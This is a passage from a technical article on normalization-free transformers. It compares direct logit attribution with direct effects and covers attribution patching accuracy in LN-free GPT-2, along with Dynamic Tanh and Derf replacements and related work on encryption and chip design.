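| Rest of the stream: (1, 1, −1, −1) | −0.07 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
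| Sum of the two | 0.27 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| Actual logit | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.5 |

With LayerNorm, the DLA values add up to the logit but differ from the direct effects, which correctly give the change in the logit when a component is removed but don't add up to the logit. DLA even has the wrong sign for the rest of the stream, since removing it would slightly raise the logit. With a fixed scale, the DLA values equal the direct effects and still add up to the logit.

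The main practical gain of an LN-free model is that researchers can divide a logit among the model's components so that each share equals the direct effect of removing that component. The original GPT-2 doesn't allow this division. Computing direct effects takes little compute even there, because a researcher only has to normalize the final vector again, without rerunning the model. In an LN-free model, researchers can also divide the shares further. For example, a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so each of those tokens gets its own exact share.

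### When the approximation fails

The size of the error follows from the two formulas. Let $u$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for one token, with the gain folded in, and suppose all the vectors have zero mean. Then

$$\mathrm{DLA}(v)-\mathrm{DE}(v)=u\cdot(r-v)\left(\frac1{\sigma_{r-v}}-\frac1{\sigma_r}\right)$$

The first factor is how much the rest of the stream supports the token. The second is how much removing the component changes the inverse of the divisor. In the example, the factors are 1 and 0.55, and their product is the difference between 0.89 and 0.34.

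DLA's relative error can be large even for a small component. If the head writes only a hundredth as much, (0.02, 0, 0, −0.02), its direct effect is 0.0009, but DLA gives 0.0089, almost ten times the true value. This vector points in nearly the same direction as the stream, so LayerNorm cancels most of its effect however small it is. Breaking a model into smaller components therefore doesn't make DLA reliable.

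DLA's error can disappear when a researcher compares two tokens. Suppose a second token's logit is the second entry of the normalized vector. Without the head, the stream is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives both tokens the same logit. The head's direct effect on the difference between the two logits is then 0.89, exactly as DLA estimates. DLA becomes less reliable for such comparisons as the rest of the stream more strongly favours one of the tokens.

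### The measured error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. They used the logit of the correct next token and measured the normalized mean absolute error:

$$\mathrm{NMAE}=\frac{\sum_i|\mathrm{DLA}_i-\mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times100\%$$

An estimate of zero for every head would have an error of exactly 100% on this measure.

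| GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LN-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The intervals for the original model and the control overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that fine-tuning alone makes DLA worse, but it clearly doesn't make DLA exact. Baroni and colleagues also found no consistent proportional relationship between the size of the error and the size of the effect, so researchers can't correct DLA in the original model by multiplying every estimate by the same number.

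The 49% may not apply to studies that compare two tokens. A single token's logit includes any amount that a head adds equally to all logits, and that amount doesn't affect the probabilities. Baroni and colleagues don't report the error in the difference between two logits, which could be much smaller, as in the example above, or larger.

The zero for the LN-free model follows from the algebra. With a fixed scale, the final layer is an affine map $N(x)=Ax+\beta$, so

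$$U\,N(r)-U\,N(r-v)=U(Ar+\beta)-U(Ar-Av+\beta)=U\!Av$$

The right-hand side is the DLA formula with the fixed scale in place of $\sigma_r$. The bias $\beta$ cancels, which is why DLA has to leave it out. The two quantities would agree for any head and any text, even if the model predicted badly. The measurement therefore tests the code and the released weights, but it could not have refuted the theory.

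This argument involves only the final normalization layer. Someone who needs only exact DLA could therefore remove just that layer, which would probably disturb the model less than removing all of them.

Exact DLA also can't reveal mechanisms that removing LN has disabled. In the LN-free model, confidence neurons have almost no effect, whether measured by DLA or by direct effect, so studying them requires a model with its final normalization intact.

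### From activation patching to attribution patching

Direct effects leave out a component's effects through later layers. Activation patching includes them, but it needs a separate run for each activation $a$ that a researcher copies from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. Patching the residual stream before each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks, at every position of a 15-token prompt, takes 180 runs.

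Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor approximation of the change in the output $f$, usually the difference between two logits:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\cdot\big(a(x_{\mathrm{clean}})-a(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a f$ is the slope of the output at the corrupted activation, and multiplying it by the full change in activation treats that slope as constant. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for every activation in the model.

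Researchers had good reason to suspect that LayerNorm caused this method's errors. LayerNorm cancels changes in a vector's length, so the gradient misses most of the effect of a patch that at first mainly changes that length. Baroni and colleagues quote the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

For example, suppose the corrupted activation is (3, 1, −1, −3), the clean one is (−3, 1, −1, 3), and $f$ is the first entry after LayerNorm. The patch changes $f$ from 1.34 to −1.34, a change of −2.68, but attribution patching estimates only −0.27. As the activation moves from the corrupted vector to the clean one, it mainly gets shorter at first, which doesn't affect LayerNorm's output. Most of the change in direction comes later, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect it. A patch that moved just 1% of the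 way would change $f$ by −0.0028, close to the estimate of −0.0027. With a fixed scale of 2, the true change and the estimate for the full patch are both −3.

Treating the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass can sometimes fix this error without changing the model. The clean and corrupted vectors in the example have the same standard deviation, so this gives −6/2.24 = −2.68, which is exactly right. A frozen scale can therefore work well for replacing one ordinary vector with another of similar size, even though it works badly for removing a large component.

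### No improvement on the name-prediction task

Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on the same 480 indirect object identification prompts they used to compare the internals of the three GPT-2 Small versions. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work particularly badly in models with normalization. If normalization were the main cause of the errors, removing it should have helped a lot there.

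For each block, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions in each model and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive result means the LN-free model had the smaller error. The average over blocks was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Attribution patching was therefore slightly less accurate without normalization, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

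Treating the 12 blocks as independent measurements gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.03 for the average, but this is only a rough guide because the blocks aren't really independent. The unit is a normalized logit difference, which researchers usually scale so that 0 is the result on the corrupted prompt and 1 is the result on the clean one. On that scale, an average improvement of more than about 0.03 per block is unlikely. If the control's error was about 1 per block, the test rules out any useful improvement, but if it was 0.1, a reduction of almost a third is still possible.

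Baroni and colleagues conclude that the method's limitations probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer. I think this is the most likely explanation, but the comparison is also consistent with another. Removing normalization could have eliminated one source of error while fine-tuning made the others worse by about as much, for example because attention and MLP layers no longer receive inputs of a standard size.

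### Softmax and GELU remain

Attention is one obvious source of the remaining errors. Suppose a head attends to two names, and the patch raises the correct name's score from 4 below the other's to 4 above it. Attention to the correct name rises from 2% to 98%, but a gradient estimate gives a rise of only 14 percentage points because softmax is almost flat at the starting scores. A fixed scale doesn't help, because softmax is applied after the scores are computed.

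The neurons in GPT-2's MLP layers cause similar errors. They use GELU, a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative inputs into nearly zero. If a patch raises a neuron's input from −3 to 1, the neuron's output rises by 0.85. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.05 because the slope at −3 is slightly negative.

In a whole model, these errors pass through many layers. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, took the vector that enters the second block of GPT-2 Small, moved it in 100 equal steps towards the vector from another prompt, and measured how far the last block's output moved. The output typically changed slowly at first and then suddenly, usually between steps 30 and 70, with the steepest change at step 52 on average. Activation patching makes the whole move at once, while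 attribution patching estimates its effect from the gentle slope at step 0.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Qwen2 and OLMo, two families of newer open models. For example, they gradually moved the activations for "The house at the end of the street was very" toward those for the same sentence with "in" as its last word. The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. In three such pairs, the difference between the logits of the two top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump affects the quantity that patching experiments usually measure.

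These models all use normalization, so the curves alone can't show what causes the jump. But Janiak and colleagues found almost straight curves in randomly initialized models with the same normalization layers, so normalization alone doesn't produce the jump, which depends on what the model learns. They also found that hundreds or thousands of MLP gates switched sign between two prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, which suggests that the MLP layers respond very non-linearly to a patch of this size.

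The jumps were sharper in larger models. If GPT-2 behaves the same way, attribution patching at this site may be less accurate in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Small, with or without normalization. Baroni and colleagues tested only Small, so their result doesn't show how much removing normalization would help at other sizes.

This result also comes from one task and one place in the model. Replacing one head's output is usually a much smaller change than replacing the whole residual stream, so a first-order estimate is more likely to work. Attention and GELU might then contribute less error, and normalization might matter more or less than it does for the whole stream. Tasks that depend more on MLP layers, such as recalling facts, could also give different results.

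A more direct test would separate the sources of error within the LN-free model by holding all attention weights at their values from the corrupted run, both when patching and when computing the gradient. GELU would then be the only non-linearity left. If most of the error disappeared, attention would be the main cause. Repeating the test in the control would show how much error normalization adds when attention weights are fixed.

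Researchers can already get better estimates with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean activations. With enough points, the estimate converges to the true effect, whatever non-linear functions the model contains. The method needs more backward passes than attribution patching, so it is slower.

### What sparse dictionaries and transcoders should gain

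Heimersheim hoped that removing normalization would help researchers study how the parts of a model interact. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The next step is to work out which earlier features activate which later ones, but normalization lies on nearly every path between them.

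Suppose feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and adds $f_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is a fixed direction. A later transcoder feature $j$ reads the normalized stream with weights $e_j$ and a bias $b_j$. If features account for the whole stream, the input to feature $j$ is

$$p_j=\frac1\sigma\sum_i w_{ij}f_i+b_j,\qquad w_{ij}=e_j^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,d_i$$

where $C$ subtracts the mean and $b_j$ includes the contribution of LayerNorm's own bias. Every quantity in $w_{ij}$ comes from the weights, so only $\sigma$ depends on the text. In an LN-free model, a constant replaces $\sigma$, and the strength of the connection between two features is a single number that researchers can compute without running the model.

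Whether the scale is fixed affects when a feature becomes active. Suppose the sum is 6, the bias is −2, and feature $j$ is active when $p_j$ is positive. If $\sigma=2$, the input is $6/2-2=1$ and the feature is active. If $\sigma=4$, the input is $6/4-2=-0.5$ and the feature is inactive. An unrelated change elsewhere in the stream can therefore switch feature $j$ off by increasing the standard deviation $\sigma$. With a fixed scale, the same earlier features always produce the same result.

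For a single prompt, the benefit is smaller. All the earlier features at a token share the same $\sigma$, so dividing by it doesn't change which of them contributes most to feature $j$. $\sigma$ also varies little between ordinary tokens in GPT-2, so its average in the original model may already give a reasonable estimate of $w_{ij}/\sigma$. The fixed scale should help most with claims about all prompts, interventions that change much of the residual stream, and unusual tokens.

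Attention scores would also become simpler. In the LN-free model, the score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, with a fixed weight for each pair (plus terms from the biases). Layer normalization also divides each pair's term by the two tokens' standard deviations. Both models use softmax to turn the scores into attention weights, so a feature's effect through attention still depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

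Two other problems would remain. First, dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the part they miss can also affect later features. Second, exact connections between features don't explain which combinations of features the model uses. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from dictionary features and found that arbitrary combinations did not behave like real activations. The results were closer when the combinations matched how often the features normally occur and how similar their directions are, but even the best artificial activations were less resistant to small disturbances than real ones.

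For future work, Baroni and colleagues suggest circuit analysis with sparse features, using a method by Marks and colleagues (2024) that searches for small networks of dictionary features that explain a behaviour. The method chooses the features using gradient-based estimates, so the attribution patching result is a reason to expect it to benefit less from removing layer normalization. An analysis that takes $w_{ij}$ directly from the weights is more likely to benefit, because it uses the part of the calculation that removal makes exact.

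Finding suitable dictionaries is a practical obstacle. Giglemiani and colleagues could use existing sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of the original GPT-2 Small, but anyone doing similar work on the LN-free model has to check that those dictionaries still fit or train new ones. The benefit of using the LN-free model is still theoretical. A useful first study to measure it would train transcoders on the control and the LN-free model with the same settings, predict the connections from the weights alone, and compare the predictions with the effects of switching features off.

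### Who has used the released models?

Heimersheim wrote in 2024 that other researchers were already using the LN-free GPT-2 Small, citing personal correspondence with Giglemiani and Janiak from August 2024. The two studies of residual stream activations described above, both co-authored by Heimersheim, appeared the following month. They are the most likely published results of that work, but the experiments they describe use models with normalization. One uses the original GPT-2 Small, and the other uses Qwen2 and OLMo. The LN-free experiments may have remained unpublished, or the correspondence may have been about something else.

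Applying the procedure of Giglemiani and colleagues, unchanged, to an LN-free model could show whether normalization helps create the flat stretches and sudden jumps. If the jump were as sharp in the LN-free model as in the control, attention, the MLP layers or both would have to be causing it, which would also help explain the attribution patching result.

The researchers who made the released models have also published the largest use of them so far. In a 2026 study, Somani also removed normalization before looking for circuits, but from a newly trained model with a different kind of attention. The study shows that the technique is useful to someone outside the original team, but it provides little evidence about the released GPT-2 models.

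Independent studies of those models are hard to find, though there may be some that don't mention the models in their titles or abstracts. The slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* at the ICLR conference in April 2026 still included an invitation for other researchers to try the models in their experiments, and listed no results from anyone who had.

Anyone using these models should check that normalization is off. The 2024 release disables it by setting $\epsilon$ to a very large value, but TransformerLens can overwrite that value when it loads the model, which turns normalization back on. Users can detect this by comparing the logits with those from the standard loading code. TransformerLens also has a function that applies the recorded scale to individual components, and it gives wrong results unless the user marks the model as having no normalization.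 To detect this error, users can compute direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect separately for a few heads, since the two should differ only by rounding error in a correctly loaded model.

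## How do transformers built without normalization compare?

Transformers can train from scratch without normalization if a bounded function replaces it. In the largest published test, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, they performed almost as well as transformers with normalization. But the function stays in the trained model, so these models lack the exactly linear readout that makes LN-free GPT-2 useful for interpretability. Nearly all of them also start from random weights, so they don't help someone who wants to study an existing model.

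### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ work as in LayerNorm, and $\alpha$ is a single learned number for each layer. Tanh acts on each entry of the vector separately. It hardly changes values near zero, but it maps large positive values close to 1 and large negative values close to −1.

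The idea came from plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in three trained transformers, for image classification, image generation and speech. The plots were nearly straight lines in early layers, but looked like a tanh curve in many deeper layers. The points from any one token lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all of that token's entries by the same number. The curve appears when many tokens are plotted together, because tokens with very large entries usually have a large standard deviation too, which makes their lines flatter. For example, assuming a mean of zero, LayerNorm turns an entry of 2 into 2 if the token's standard deviation is 1, but an entry of 50 into only 2.5 if the standard deviation is 20.

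About 99% of the points lay in the nearly linear middle of the curve. Zhu and colleagues suspect that normalization matters mainly because it squashes the other 1% or so. Their plots don't include a language model, but GPT-2's first token, which has an unusually long vector, would fit the pattern.

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm. If $y_i$ is RMSNorm's output for entry $x_i$ (before the gain), then

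$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(1-\frac{y_i^2}{H}\right)$$

If we treat $1/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ as a constant $a$, the only function with this derivative that passes through zero is $y=\sqrt H\tanh(ax/\sqrt H)$, which is DyT with $\alpha=a/\sqrt H$. If we instead treat $S$, the sum of the squares of all the other entries, as constant, we get $y=\sqrt H\,x/\sqrt{x^2+S}$. This function is also S-shaped, but its handling of outliers is closer to normalization than DyT's is.

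The next table compares the three operations on the vector from the earlier examples. DyT has $\alpha=0.1$ and a gain of 5, so for small inputs it matches a fixed scale of 2.

| Input | LayerNorm | Fixed scale of 2 | DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, −2, −2) | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | (2, 0, −1, −1) | (1.90, 0, −0.99, −0.99) |
| Ten times as large | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | (20, 0, −10, −10) | (5.00, 0, −4.82, −4.82) |

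DyT acts much like a fixed scale on the first vector and keeps the second from becoming too large. But it also distorts the second vector's direction, because the first entry is no longer twice the size of the others. LayerNorm and the fixed scale both keep those proportions.

### Results in language models

Zhu and colleagues trained four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, on 200 billion tokens of The Pile. They trained each size once with RMSNorm, which LLaMA normally uses, and once with DyT.

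| Model | Training loss, RMSNorm | Training loss, DyT | Average score on 15 tasks (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.59 | 1.60 | 51.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.53 | 1.54 | 52.9% |
| LLaMA 34B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 53.6% |
| LLaMA 70B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 54.9% |

The average scores match to the last published digit. The models are much larger than any from which researchers have removed normalization by fine-tuning, and the gap doesn't grow with size.

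The starting value of $\alpha$ in DyT needed more tuning in language models than in image models, where 0.5 usually worked. Zhu and colleagues tuned it for LLaMA with training runs of 30 billion tokens. The 7B model did best with 0.8 in the attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere, while the 70B model needed 0.2 and 0.05. The best values depended on the width of the residual stream and hardly at all on depth. This is consistent with the derivation from RMSNorm, where $a/\sqrt H$ shrinks as the stream gets wider.

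They also had to multiply the embeddings by a learned number that starts at $\sqrt H$. Without this scaling, the activations were initially so small that training made little progress. RMSNorm would have enlarged them automatically.

On one H100 GPU, DyT cut the time for a forward pass through LLaMA 7B by 7.8% and the time for a training step by 8.2%. DyT saves time because it doesn't compute any statistics, though it still evaluates a tanh for every entry.

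### Derf and the search for a better function

Two of the researchers behind DyT also worked on a follow-up. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, first looked for the properties that a replacement function needs, by training an image classifier (ViT-Base) with deliberately altered functions:

- **Centred on zero.** Shifting the curve by up to 0.5 sideways did little harm, but training failed after a shift of 2 in any direction.
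- **Bounded.** Unbounded functions did slightly worse than clipped versions of themselves, and those that grew too quickly didn't train at all.
- **Sensitive near zero.** A flat stretch around zero lowered accuracy, and training failed when the stretch ran from −3 to 3.
- **Monotonic.** Functions that rise and then fall again reached 80.7% to 81.6%, against 82.6% for the best steadily rising one. Steadily falling functions worked nearly as well as rising ones.

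Chen and colleagues then assembled candidates from common mathematical functions, modified them by shifting, scaling, mirroring, rotating or clipping, and kept those with all four properties. They report results for 16 functions on ViT-Base and on two models that generate images. The winner on all three was the error function, which gives Derf:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)=\gamma\odot\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{erf}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}dt$$

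Here $s$ is one more learned number per layer, which shifts the curve sideways. The error function is a slightly steeper S-curve than tanh, equaling 0.84 at $z=1$ where tanh equals 0.76. On ViT-Base, Derf scored 82.8%, tanh with the same learned shift 82.6%, and LayerNorm 82.3%.

The best of 16 similar functions will tend to look better than it is, because it wins partly by chance. But Derf also beat both DyT and normalization on speech and DNA models, which were not used in the search. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from imitating normalization closely, since the curve that comes from holding $S$ constant was also a candidate and only equalled LayerNorm on ViT-Base.

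There is less evidence for language models. Chen and colleagues tested one, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText. Its validation loss was 2.94 with LayerNorm, 2.94 with Derf and 2.97 with DyT, after they tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for both replacements. Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.07 nats. By this rough comparison, Derf raises the loss less than removing normalization does, though the two kinds of experiment have different baselines.

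Elsewhere, Derf outperforms normalization even though it fits the training data less closely. In all ten models that Chen and colleagues checked, the version with normalization had the lowest training loss, Derf came second and DyT last. They suggest that a function with so few adjustable numbers makes overfitting harder, which would help image models trained on the same pictures many times. It would help a language model much less if most of its text is new, and Derf's tie with LayerNorm on GPT-2 fits that explanation.

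### Smaller experiments are less favourable

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, tested DyT in GPT-2-style models with far less data. Each run lasted 5,000 steps and used 1 million to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how much DyT changed the validation loss compared with LayerNorm.

| Parameters | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 118 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
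| 64 million | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
| 124 million | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354 million | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

The large gain in the first cell overstates DyT's advantage. A 5,000-step run processes about 164 million tokens, so it repeated the same million tokens more than 160 times. The model with LayerNorm memorized them, reaching a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. DyT's validation loss was 6.82, which is still too high for a useful language model.

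Verma concludes that DyT acts as a regularizer, meaning it limits how closely a model can fit its data. This helps when the model would otherwise memorize its training text and hurts when it has enough text. In support of this, a LayerNorm model that randomly dropped half its activations during training reached almost the same loss as DyT on 118 million tokens (4.30 against 4.31).

Slow training explains a good part of the penalty on the larger dataset, which at first looks like a serious failure to replicate. When Verma doubled the number of steps for the 64-million-parameter model, the gap to LayerNorm fell from 0.68 to 0.36 nats. A shortage of tokens per parameter is a less convincing explanation. Verma's highest ratio is 1.84 tokens per parameter, but DyT matched RMSNorm in the 70B LLaMA, which had only 2.9 and trained for about 50,000 steps.

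The settings may matter too. Verma's description of the models doesn't mention the embedding multiplier that Zhu and colleagues needed for LLaMA. If it was missing, the early activations were probably too small, and a larger $\alpha$ should have helped. Raising the starting value from 0.5 to 3 did help, cutting the penalty from 42.0% to 15.5% on 118 million tokens. Verma interprets this as evidence that a larger $\alpha$ loosens the bound, which is hard to accept as it stands because, for any given input, a larger $\alpha$ pushes tanh further into its flat part.

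Chen and colleagues tested DyT at the same size as Verma's second model and got a loss about 1% above LayerNorm's. That result is probably a better guide to what a tuned model can do. DyT still did worse than LayerNorm, even though the team had reason to be fair to it.

Verma also found that two of six DyT runs with a small Llama-style model failed to train, with the loss staying at about 7.4. Replacing the model's gated MLP layers, which multiply two signals together, with ones that use a GELU gate made all three repeat runs converge. Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models trained without this problem, but it is probably worth running more than one seed when using DyT in a new architecture.

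Other researchers have also had to adjust DyT. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports using the embedding multiplier to make a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA converge. The model's largest activations shrank, and its attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less than before. In Sun and colleagues' models, by contrast, DyT made attention sinks more common. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) limits tanh's input with a data-derived bound to stop activations from growing with depth. Its 1-billion-parameter model trained only 1.6% faster than one with RMSNorm.

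### Why a bounded function can train from scratch

Without the tanh, DyT reduces to $\alpha x$, which scales every input by the same learnable constant. This scaling alone didn't keep training stable in the two image classifiers that Zhu and colleagues tested. The models reached 58.5% and 61.0% accuracy before training diverged, compared with 80.3% and 82.5% with tanh. Chen and colleagues found that a plain linear function also failed in ViT-Base, but that clipping its output at −1 and 1 was enough to bring accuracy to 82.2%.

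The reason is how quickly the residual stream can grow. With a fixed scale, a stream twice as large gives the next layer an input twice as large, so the layer can add twice as much. Let $r_0$ be the size of the stream at the start and $r_L$ its size after $L$ layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. If each layer can add up to $k$ times the stream's current size, then

$$r_L\le r_0(1+k)^L$$

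A bounded function limits each layer's input, so for given weights a layer can add at most some amount $b$, however large the stream already is:

$$r_L\le r_0+Lb$$

LayerNorm has the same effect, because it gives every layer an input of standard size. Suppose $r_0=1$ and both $k$ and $b$ are 0.1. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, so $L=96$. The first limit is then about 9,400 and the second is 10.6. These are worst cases, because the outputs of real layers don't all point in the same direction, but early in training nothing else limits the size of the stream. Bounded functions also weaken the gradient for extreme entries. At $\alpha x=4$, the slope of tanh is about a thousandth of its slope at zero, whereas multiplying by a fixed scale has the same slope everywhere.

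The function that replaces normalization does not have to be strictly bounded. Chen and colleagues trained ViT-Base successfully with functions that grow logarithmically without limit, but functions that grow as the two-thirds power grew too fast for training to work. Training also worked when they mixed 10% of a linear function into a bounded one, but failed at 50%.

A pretrained GPT-2 has passed this stage, and its weights already keep most tokens within a stable range that a constant can fit. TaperNorm models start from random weights, but they also use full normalization for the first 5% of training.

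Some transformers, however, can train without normalization from the start. Nabeshima's (2024) four-layer TinyModel did, and with so few layers the stream has little room to grow. Zhu and colleagues also tested three older methods that control the weights instead of the activations. Two, Fixup and SkipInit, choose the starting weights carefully. They needed much lower learning rates and reached only 77.2% and 74.1% accuracy with ViT-B, against 82.3% for LayerNorm. The third, σReparam, reached 82.5%. Throughout training, it limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

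σReparam deserves more attention from interpretability researchers than it seems to have had. Its rescaling depends only on the weights, so a finished model could store the rescaled matrices and have nothing left to compute per token. Zhu and colleagues' comparison covers only image models, though, and a language model may be harder to train this way.

### DyT and Derf against a fixed scale

| | Fixed scale | DyT | Derf |
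|---|---|---|---|
| Computes statistics for each token | no | no | no |
| Leaves a non-linear function in the model | no | yes (tanh) | yes (erf) |
| Needs training from scratch | no, fine-tuning is enough | in nearly all published work | in all of Chen and colleagues' experiments |
| Folds into the neighbouring weights | completely | only the gain and bias | only the gain and bias |

For interpretability, the second and fourth rows matter most. If an attention head and the rest of the stream each contribute 2 to an entry of 4, the DyT layer from the earlier example outputs 1.90, and removing the head lowers the output by 0.91. The head and the rest of the stream have equal effects, which add up to 1.83, close to the full output. If each contributes 20 to an entry of 40, the output is 5.00, but removing the head lowers it by only 0.18. So direct logit attribution would be nearly exact for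 ordinary entries and badly wrong for extreme ones, whereas with a fixed scale it is exact for both.

Unlike LayerNorm, DyT computes each output entry from only one input entry, so one component cannot rescale all the others through a shared divisor. This advantage is limited because the features that researchers look for are usually directions spread over many entries, and two features that both use a saturated entry still interfere with each other.

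DyT's output is also bounded, so using it before the unembedding limits how far apart two logits can be, as a final LayerNorm does. Fixed scales set no such limit, and the LN-free GPT-2 XL has losses in the hundreds of thousands on three documents. A model with DyT before the unembedding could not produce losses that large.

A clipped linear function might combine some of the benefits. It is exactly linear for every entry within its limits, and it matched LayerNorm's 82.3% on ViT-Base once Chen and colleagues added the learned shift. In Verma's language models, it did worse than DyT on 118 million tokens (+25.6% against +18.8%). Nobody seems to have tried it in a large language model.

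nGPT, which Loshchilov and colleagues introduced in 2024, sometimes appears in lists of transformers without normalization layers, but it belongs at the opposite end of the scale. It drops the usual LayerNorm or RMSNorm layers and instead rescales vectors to length 1 throughout the network, including the embeddings, the weight vectors and the token's hidden state after each update. Its purpose is faster training. The divisor for the hidden state still depends on the token, so nGPT keeps the very operation that interpretability researchers want to remove.

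### Toy models for interpretability

Nabeshima built TinyModel, a transformer without normalization, for interpretability research and released it with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. It was trained on TinyStories, so it can only write simple children's stories. Researchers can study connections between its features without having to account for normalization, but they can't use it to study abilities that need a larger model. They can study some of those abilities in LN-free GPT-2.

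Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) used DyT in even smaller models. In *SCALAR*, they measured how sparsely the features in one layer connect to those in the next. One of the methods they compared, the Jacobian sparse autoencoder, trains the feature dictionaries with a penalty on these connections. The penalty requires computing the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, at every training step.

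LayerNorm makes that table large, because each output entry depends on every input entry of the same token. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, LayerNorm's Jacobian has $nH^2$ numbers, while DyT's has only $nH$. In GPT-2 Small, with 1,024 tokens and a width of 768, that is about 604 million numbers against 786,000. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 gigabytes and 3 megabytes. Fillingham and colleagues list 768 megabytes for LayerNorm, which doesn't match their formula. They mention another solution, which is to remove normalization by fine-tuning, as Heimersheim did. A fixed scale would make this part of the calculation even simpler, since its Jacobian is the same for every token.

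One experiment used DyT in a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The Jacobian method reduced a measure of connections across the MLP layers by 8.5% overall compared with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The measure fell in the two middle layers but rose in the first and last.

SCALAR also seems to be the only case of fitting DyT into an already trained language model. Fillingham and colleagues write that they fine-tuned their model to replace LayerNorm with DyT, but the appendix they cite for this step describes the function without giving the schedule or the effect on the loss. The whole model takes at most five minutes to train, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same would work in GPT-2 or LLaMA.

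It might, because DyT is almost the same as a fixed scale near zero, to which GPT-2 can adapt, and its bound would limit the damage from the oversized first token. But it would also squash some of the extreme entries that GPT-2's attention sinks depend on. A direct comparison on GPT-2 Small would take only a few GPU hours.

### Replacing normalization for speed or encryption

Engineers replaced normalization in trained models before interpretability researchers did, for different reasons. *THE-X* (2022) aimed to run small BERT text classifiers on encrypted input, so a server could process a user's text without being able to read it. It used homomorphic encryption, which handles additions and multiplications but needs a great deal of computation for the division and square root in LayerNorm. THE-X therefore replaced LayerNorm with a gain and bias for each entry, trained to imitate the original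 layer's output.

THE-X's replacement for layer normalization is effectively a fixed scale, and it came two years before Heimersheim's work on GPT-2. The model lost little accuracy on the tested tasks. But small errors matter less when classifying a sentence than when predicting every next token, and THE-X also changed the softmax and the GELU, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing normalization.

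*SLAB* (2024) aimed to make models faster, mostly image models. During training, it gradually replaces LayerNorm with a form of batch normalization by mixing the two outputs, much as TaperNorm later did with a fixed scale. After training, the new layer can be folded into the neighbouring weights, as batch normalization always can. SLAB reports similar accuracy at lower latency. The resulting layer is as linear as a fixed scale, but it is trained using batch statistics, and the method was not designed to preserve an existing model's internals.

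Chip designers also have a reason to replace normalization. Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026) point out in *LENS* that transformer processors need special circuits for normalization and softmax, which take up space that could be used for matrix multiplication. They replace each LayerNorm with a tiny neural network that takes the token's vector as input and outputs two numbers, one to multiply the vector by and one to add to it. Two more small networks replace softmax.

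They also put the new parts into a pretrained language model, Pythia-14M, which made its predictions nearly random, and then retrained it on a subset of The Pile. The replacement appeared to succeed, because the retrained model had a slightly lower loss than the original on held-out text from that subset. But its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had fallen from 12% to zero.

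Retraining worked better when Liu and colleagues first trained the models themselves on 3 billion tokens and then reused all of that text after the replacement. The final loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 nats above the original's for models with 14 to 70 million parameters. This comparison favors the altered models, because they went through the text twice and the originals only once. When Liu and colleagues gave an original image model the same extra training, it overtook the altered version.

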